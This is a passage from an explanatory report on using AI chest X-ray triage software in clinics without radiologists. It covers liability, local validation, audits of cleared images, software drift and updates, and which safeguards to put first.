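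In Britain, naming the nurse on the report wouldn't satisfy the law either. The employer may assign clinical evaluation only to someone with adequate training, and it can't delegate its own legal duties. If it assigned the reading to a nurse who couldn't do it, the regulator could hold the employer responsible for the arrangement, whatever name was on the report.

A patient harmed by a wrong reading might also go uncompensated. Courts in England and India judge clinicians largely by accepted professional practice. A nurse who followed an approved protocol, got a "clear" result and found nothing worrying when she examined the patient has probably not been negligent. If the software performed as advertised, its manufacturer may not be liable either. A patient who lost months of treatment could then have no one to claim from, even though the clinic had a named person responsible for every reading.

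If she is found liable, the result can be unfair to her. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from a research programme at the University of York, argues that clinicians may bear the legal consequences of AI recommendations that they neither understand nor control. The term compares them to a heat sink, the part of a machine that draws off unwanted heat. A manufacturer that expects the user to take the blame also has less reason to fix a weakness in the product.

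There is still a case for naming a responsible person. Patient Safety Learning reports that respondents to the Commission's call for evidence largely agreed that accountability shouldn't rest with one individual or institution, but that health professionals wanted clinical accountability to continue. When responsibility is shared, everyone may assume that someone else is checking. A patient also needs to know whom to ask about a result.

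People should probably be held responsible only for what they can do. The nurse can take responsibility for examining the patient, noticing when a "clear" result doesn't fit the symptoms, and making sure that a flagged patient gets the next test. She can't answer for whether a faint shadow behind the heart is a tumour. That responsibility has to go to someone who can find out how often the software misses such things and stop using it if it misses too many. For a small clinic, this will usually be the health ministry or the organisation running the programme.

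## The safeguards that substitution would need

A ministry or screening programme that takes responsibility for the software's readings has to find the errors and limit the harm they do. No single safeguard deals with all of the errors, because in the clinics and trials described so far they had several causes, including thresholds that did not suit the X-ray machine, poor images, and diseases the software was not built to look for.

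### Before the first patient

The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment Fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) tells hospitals to define the problem before they choose a product. A clinic without a radiologist could write down the one question the software may be used to answer, such as "Does this adult need a sputum test for tuberculosis?", and list the patients it may not be used for. This costs nothing, and it reminds staff that a low tuberculosis score is no evidence that a patient's heart is healthy.

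The list of excluded patients matters because staff may assume the software covers everyone. The College's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to move urgent head scans to the front of the queue, although the product is not approved for children. A child with bleeding in the brain waits several hours. The radiographer saw the bleeding but told nobody, assuming the AI would flag it. The hospital then puts every child's scan at the front of the queue. A rural clinic could likewise send every excluded patient's X-ray to a distant radiologist.

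Substitution would next need a silent trial on the clinic's own images, because software often does worse in use than in the manufacturer's tests. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) tested a product that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Across 17 American facilities it found 86.8% of cases, compared with 94.9% in the test of 499 scans behind its FDA clearance. It found 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the main artery to the lungs but only 72.9% of the smallest. The two tests covered different patients and perhaps different versions of the software, which may explain part of the gap. But the radiologists whose reports served as the standard had seen the AI's results, which probably made it look more accurate than it was.

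A clinic that takes 30 X-rays a day would collect 600 in a month. Having a radiologist read them all would cost $1,200 to $3,000 at the $2 to $5 per X-ray that one West African hospital charged for teleradiology. A trial of this size can detect only a large problem. If 100 of the X-rays showed disease and the software found 87 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

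For tuberculosis, the programme also needs sputum results to set a threshold. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends testing everyone in the pilot, not just people above a guessed score. Where the disease is too rare to make that affordable, a programme can start with a low threshold and raise it if the laboratory can't keep up, as the team in Manila did.

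### While the patient is still there

Poor images need a separate rule because accuracy studies tend to exclude them. Mansuri and colleagues excluded 8,127 of 40,490 scans (20%) because radiologists had described the quality as inadequate. A Brazilian study of chest X-ray software, *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, also excluded technically inadequate images. The published figures therefore don't show how the software handles a blurred X-ray or one that cuts off the base of a lung.

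Ourselin and Pfister (2023) recommend "guardrails" that check each image entering the software and each result it produces. In a clinic, the radiographer can check that both lungs are fully in the picture and that the patient is standing straight and has breathed in deeply enough. A repeat X-ray takes a few minutes and adds a second small dose of radiation. If the repeat is no better, the clinic should record "no result" and give the patient the same next step as someone the software has flagged. In the village trial in Lesotho and South Africa, about one person in 27 had no usable reading, and a programme that counted these people as clear would send them home unchecked.

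A sputum test for tuberculosis, which cost $10.51 in the same trial, corrects most of the software's false alarms. But it can't help patients whom the software wrongly clears unless staff can order the test for another reason. The simplest rule is to test anyone with symptoms, whatever the score.

The Nigerian screening camps nominally followed this rule. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* reports that using the software's score alone would have found 81 cases from 738 sputum tests. Testing people with symptoms as well brought the totals to 85 cases and 1,021 tests. The four extra cases took about 71 tests each, or roughly $740 per case at the test price in Lesotho and South Africa. But about 2,150 people with symptoms and a low score never gave a sample. If they were as likely to be ill as those who did, the camps missed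 about 30 more cases. The true number is probably lower, since those who could cough up sputum may have been more seriously ill.

Staff should also be able to order a test when an X-ray worries them, even if the AI score is below the threshold. A worker in Manila told Carnimeo and colleagues that this was the one thing they wanted, then added, "but it uses resources, so maybe not." A programme could set aside a few tests a day for this. The results would also show whether the staff's suspicions were worth acting on.

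### A radiologist who answers in time

Some X-rays will still need a human expert. The clinic's software should send these to a distant radiologist automatically, because staff often don't use teleradiology even when they have it, as in South Africa's national system.

Each image should also have a deadline for its reading, and the clinic should decide in advance what to do if no answer arrives. For a cough that has lasted a month, the deadline might be the next working day, after which the nurse refers the patient anyway. For a patient struggling to breathe, it might be 30 minutes, after which the doctor treats or transfers the patient without the reading. A commercial service, at least, can answer that quickly. If the clinic sent six of its 30 daily X-rays, it would pay $12 to $30 a day at the West African price, though an urgent service would presumably charge more. No trial seems to have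 tested how patients fare when a clinic acts on a missed deadline.

### Software that declines to decide

Most triage software gives a result for every image, however unusual. Adding a third result, "uncertain", lets it pass difficult images to a person. *AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for pulmonary oedema, which is fluid in the lungs, often caused by heart failure.

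AT-CXR begins with two checks. One measures how far the new X-ray differs from the images in a reference set. The program turns the X-ray into a list of measurements of brightness and texture, *z*, and calculates its distance from the average list, *μ*:

*d* = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. With a single measurement, *d* would be the number of standard deviations from the average. The system classes an X-ray as unfamiliar if its *d* is higher than that of 95% of the reference images. In the other check, a neural network estimates the probability of oedema.

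The X-ray then goes through up to four steps:

1. If the image is familiar and the probability is at least 0.60, the system accepts the result.
2. Otherwise, the network reads several slightly altered copies of the image, for example rotated or with a different contrast. If the probability stays high and barely changes, the system accepts the result.
3. If that fails, four different networks vote, and the system accepts the result if at least three agree.
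4. If they don't, a general-purpose model, GPT-4.1-mini, suggests an answer and gives a reason. The system puts the X-ray in a folder called "Human Intervention Needed".

As Li and colleagues write the rule, an X-ray with a 2% probability of oedema can't pass at the first step, because 2% is below 0.60. This may be a slip in the notation, but requiring more checks before clearing anyone would be sensible in a clinic without a radiologist, because a wrong "clear" is the error that people there are least likely to catch.

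The vote is weaker protection than it looks. Each of the four networks was wrong about 13% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, three or more would be wrong together on only about 0.8% of X-rays. But Li and colleagues trained all four on the same images, so the networks probably make some of the same mistakes.

The system was right about 95.3% of X-rays, counting its suggestions for those it passed to a human. On the 80% it was most confident about, its error rate was 1.4%, compared with 6.5% to 9.1% for the single networks. In this version, GPT-4.1-mini also chose which check to run next. A version that ran the checks in a fixed order did almost as well. It was right about 93.8% overall and had an error rate of 1.5% on its most confident 80%. A clinic with a poor connection would do better with the fixed order, and it could leave out GPT-4.1-mini altogether by sending the undecided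 X-rays straight to a radiologist.

Li and colleagues tested AT-CXR on 1,000 images from one public collection, half of which showed oedema. About 97% of its positive results were correct. At the same accuracy, that share would fall to about 61% if only 5% of patients had oedema. They don't report how many X-rays the system left for humans to read, which a clinic would need to know before hiring a radiologist. The system hasn't been tested in a clinic or on images from a new place, where its check for unfamiliar images would matter most. That check would probably flag images from a new X-ray machine, because the grey values would change across the whole picture, but it is less likely to flag a small tumour in an otherwise ordinary image.

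Not every product can be adapted this way. The software that Mansuri and colleagues studied shows only "yes" or "no" for each scan, so a hospital can't pick out the borderline cases. An "uncertain" result also protects patients only if someone follows it up. In the earlier experiment on withholding doubtful AI results, people missed more cases, perhaps because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

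### What cleared patients take home

Patients who believe an X-ray has ruled out disease have less reason to come back if their symptoms persist, although some staff in Manila expected missed patients to do so. The woman in the earlier study whose X-ray showed an abnormal blood vessel remembered only that she didn't have tuberculosis or COVID-19.

A clinic can give each cleared patient a slip that explains what the software looked for and that it misses some people. The slip should give a date to come back if the cough hasn't gone, and list symptoms that need urgent care, such as coughing up blood or breathlessness at rest. It costs a few cents and takes a minute of the nurse's time. The nurse should read it aloud, since some patients can't read. At the return visit, the patient should get a sputum test or a radiologist's reading, because the software may well clear them again.

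Nobody seems to have tested whether advice to return brings missed patients back. It can't help people without symptoms until they develop some, and Reither and colleagues found that 46 of the 100 people with confirmed tuberculosis in their trial had none of the four main symptoms. Even a direct referral often fails, as it did at the tent clinic in Blantyre. Return advice is worth giving because it is cheap, but a programme shouldn't count on it to catch many missed cases.

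### How many cleared images to check

The people who run the programme need to know how often a "clear" result is wrong. They can find out by having a radiologist re-read a random sample of the images that the software cleared. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

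(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if a radiologist checks 300 images and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 0.1%, the radiologist has to check about 3,000 images without finding an error.

A clinic that clears 20 images a day would need 150 working days to collect 3,000, even if a radiologist re-read every one. If the radiologist re-read only one in ten, it would take about six years, and the clinic would probably have changed its software several times by then. Thirty such clinics, each sending two images a day, would reach 3,000 in 50 working days. At three to four minutes an image, the radiologist would spend three or four hours a day on them. The audit would cost $6,000 to $15,000 at the West African price, or $200 to $500 per clinic.

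Finding a few errors doesn't make the audit useless, but it raises the limit:

| Errors found in 3,000 images | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

A rate of 0.1% is a demanding standard. In the British silent trial, about one in 400 "normal" results missed something important, so an audit of 3,000 would have found seven or eight errors. A ministry should decide in advance what error rate it will accept, or it may be tempted to approve whatever the audit finds.

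Pooling can also hide a bad clinic. Suppose a faulty detector at one of the 30 clinics makes 5% of its "clear" results wrong. The overall error rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the 100 images from that clinic would contain about five errors. The auditors should therefore break the results down by clinic, machine and software version. A computer should choose the images, so that staff can't leave out awkward ones. It should also mix in some flagged images, because a radiologist who knows that the software has cleared every image may look less carefully.

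### Disease that no reader could see

Re-reading shows whether the software missed something a radiologist can see, but some diseases don't show on an X-ray. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in rural South Africa that found 99 people with tuberculosis by testing sputum. A senior radiologist judged the lungs of 80.8% of them abnormal, but the other 19 people's lungs looked normal. If the software had cleared only those 19, re-reading every image would have found no errors.

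CT scans show the same problem for other diseases. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compares the software's results with CT scans of 940 patients, but doesn't count findings that an ordinary X-ray can't show, such as nodules smaller than 6 mm and traces of fluid. That is a fair way to judge the software, but a patient with a 5 mm cancer still gets a "clear" result.

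For tuberculosis, a programme can instead test sputum from a random sample of the people the software cleared. In Uganda, 43,886 people scored below the threshold, and *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* recommends finding out how many such people are ill, if resources permit. Testing 3,000 of them at $10.51 each would cost about $31,500. The laboratory would expect to find three cases if 0.1% were ill, which would mean the software's sensitivity was about 90%, and nine cases if 0.3% were ill, which would mean it was about 74%. The count could vary by chance, but seven or more cases would be unlikely if only 0.1% were ill.

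*Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* estimates that a Ugandan team would spend $128,100 to screen 18,200 people and find 100 cases. The audit would add about a quarter to that team's budget, but a national programme could spread the cost by running one audit for each software version and type of X-ray machine.

Programmes could also look in hospital records for patients the software missed. Reither and colleagues checked tuberculosis registers to see whether the people they had diagnosed were on treatment. A programme could use the same registers to check whether the software had cleared any newly diagnosed patients in the previous six months. This needs no extra tests and can find disease that didn't show on the X-ray, but it misses anyone who is never diagnosed. It would also need reliable patient records, which many clinics don't have.

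### Drift, updates and the power to stop

Software can become less accurate without any change to its code because the patients or the equipment change, which engineers call drift. Audits detect drift slowly, so clinics need a quicker signal, and the Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking the share of images the software flags. A clinic that X-rays 600 people a month and normally flags 20% of them would expect about 120 flags. Fewer than 90 or more than 150 would be very unlikely by chance. A bad winter for pneumonia could also push the number up, so an unusual month calls for an investigation but doesn't prove that the software is at fault.

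This count would have caught one of the worst threshold errors in the evidence. Fehr and colleagues ran three versions of CAD4TB on the same X-rays with the threshold at 40:

| Version | People sent for a sputum test | Tuberculosis cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33.3% |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 without changing its threshold would have missed three times as many cases. But the laboratory's workload would also have fallen by more than three-quarters, and staff would notice the drop within days if someone had told them what to look for.

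Some changes don't affect the number of flags much. The College describes an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT scans. The old and new versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of scans, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was enough to change the follow-up. Updates to imaging equipment can be just as disruptive. After one, the share of women flagged by a breast-screening AI tripled to nearly half.

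Before installing an update, a programme should therefore run it on a few hundred stored images with known results. This costs little, but choosing the new threshold takes some care. In the South African survey, catching 79.8% of cases meant sending 27.0% of people for a test under version 5 and 33.5% under version 7. A team that switched to version 7 without ordering more tests would probably have missed more cases. Fehr and colleagues say it isn't clear whether stored images are enough or whether each version needs a new pilot. They want regulators to make companies explain what has changed in each version, information that developers have treated as a trade secret.

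Someone also has to know which version of the software is running. Mansuri and colleagues couldn't confirm that the hospitals were using the version the FDA had cleared. AT-CXR is a good model because it saves the software versions, thresholds and the result of each check with every X-ray, so an investigator could later work out why it cleared a particular patient.

The College also wants each hospital to name a person responsible for monitoring. For small clinics, that person should work for the ministry or the programme and have the power to stop the software everywhere without asking the vendor. The limits that trigger action should be put in writing in advance. In the College's example, disagreement between the AI and the radiologist on pneumothorax cases rises from 3% to 8% between audits, which leads to a review and closer monitoring. A clinic without a radiologist can instead track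 the shares of images flagged and rejected, and the number of errors found in the audit.

A clinic can realistically stop using the software only if it has a fallback ready for the next morning. It might send all its images to a radiologist for a week, or go back to testing everyone with a long cough. Without a fallback, the person in charge will be under pressure to leave faulty software running. Nurses and radiographers also need an easy way to report errors, including near misses, which the College counts as incidents. The district hospital should be able to report them too, because a patient whose illness was missed may well go there instead of returning to the clinic.

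### Loosening oversight in stages

A new programme can start with a radiologist reading every image and reduce the checks as evidence builds up. Utah's 2026 pilot of AI prescribing follows the same principle.

For X-rays, each stage has to cover a large number of images. By the rule of three, 100 checks without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 show that it is below 0.6%. A radiologist for a group of clinics might read every X-ray before the patient gets a result until the AI has cleared 500 images, then read every X-ray by the next day until it has cleared 3,000, and then read only a random sample. The clinics should go back a stage whenever they start using a new version of the AI or a new X-ray machine, though perhaps not to the beginning. Nobody has shown that these steps are the right ones, and they depend on having a radiologist available for several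 months. A country that can't arrange that will struggle to run the later audits.

### Which safeguards matter most

Few clinics could afford all of these safeguards at once. The order below is a judgement based on which errors are likely to do the most harm in each situation:

| Priority | Tuberculosis screening | Routine chest X-rays | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sputum test for everyone flagged | Distant radiologist for every image not cleared | Examination and ultrasound, whatever the software shows |
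| 2 | Local threshold, rechecked after every change of machine or version | Silent trial on local images | Distant radiologist with a short time limit |
| 3 | Sputum test for people with symptoms and a low score | Re-reading a sample of cleared images | Rejection of poor images |
| 4 | Sputum tests for a sample of cleared people | Rejection of poor images and an "uncertain" result | An "uncertain" result |
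| 5 | Return advice | Return advice | Re-reading a sample of cleared images |

In tuberculosis screening, a distant radiologist is a lower priority than any of the five safeguards. *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* reports that, among 1,392 clinic patients with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, the software detected tuberculosis as well as an expert who read the images remotely. Paying for that expert would help patients with other diseases but would probably find few extra cases of tuberculosis. The trial in the villages of Lesotho and South Africa comes closest to testing all five safeguards. It had the first two and followed up the people it diagnosed, but it didn't systematically check those the software had cleared.

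Routine X-rays are different because no single test can confirm or rule out disease in all the patients the software flags. Based on the Finnish accuracy figures, 781 of 1,000 patients would still need a reader. A clinic that can't get a reader shouldn't use the software to replace a radiologist for general reading, even if its "normal" results are nearly always right.

An audit may protect future patients, but it comes too late to help a patient in an emergency. Staff have to act on what they can see and measure, such as falling blood oxygen or a chest that moves on only one side. If the clinic has no ultrasound and no radiologist available at night, an AI flag can still be a good reason to transfer someone to hospital. A "clear" result should never be the reason for keeping a very sick patient at the clinic.
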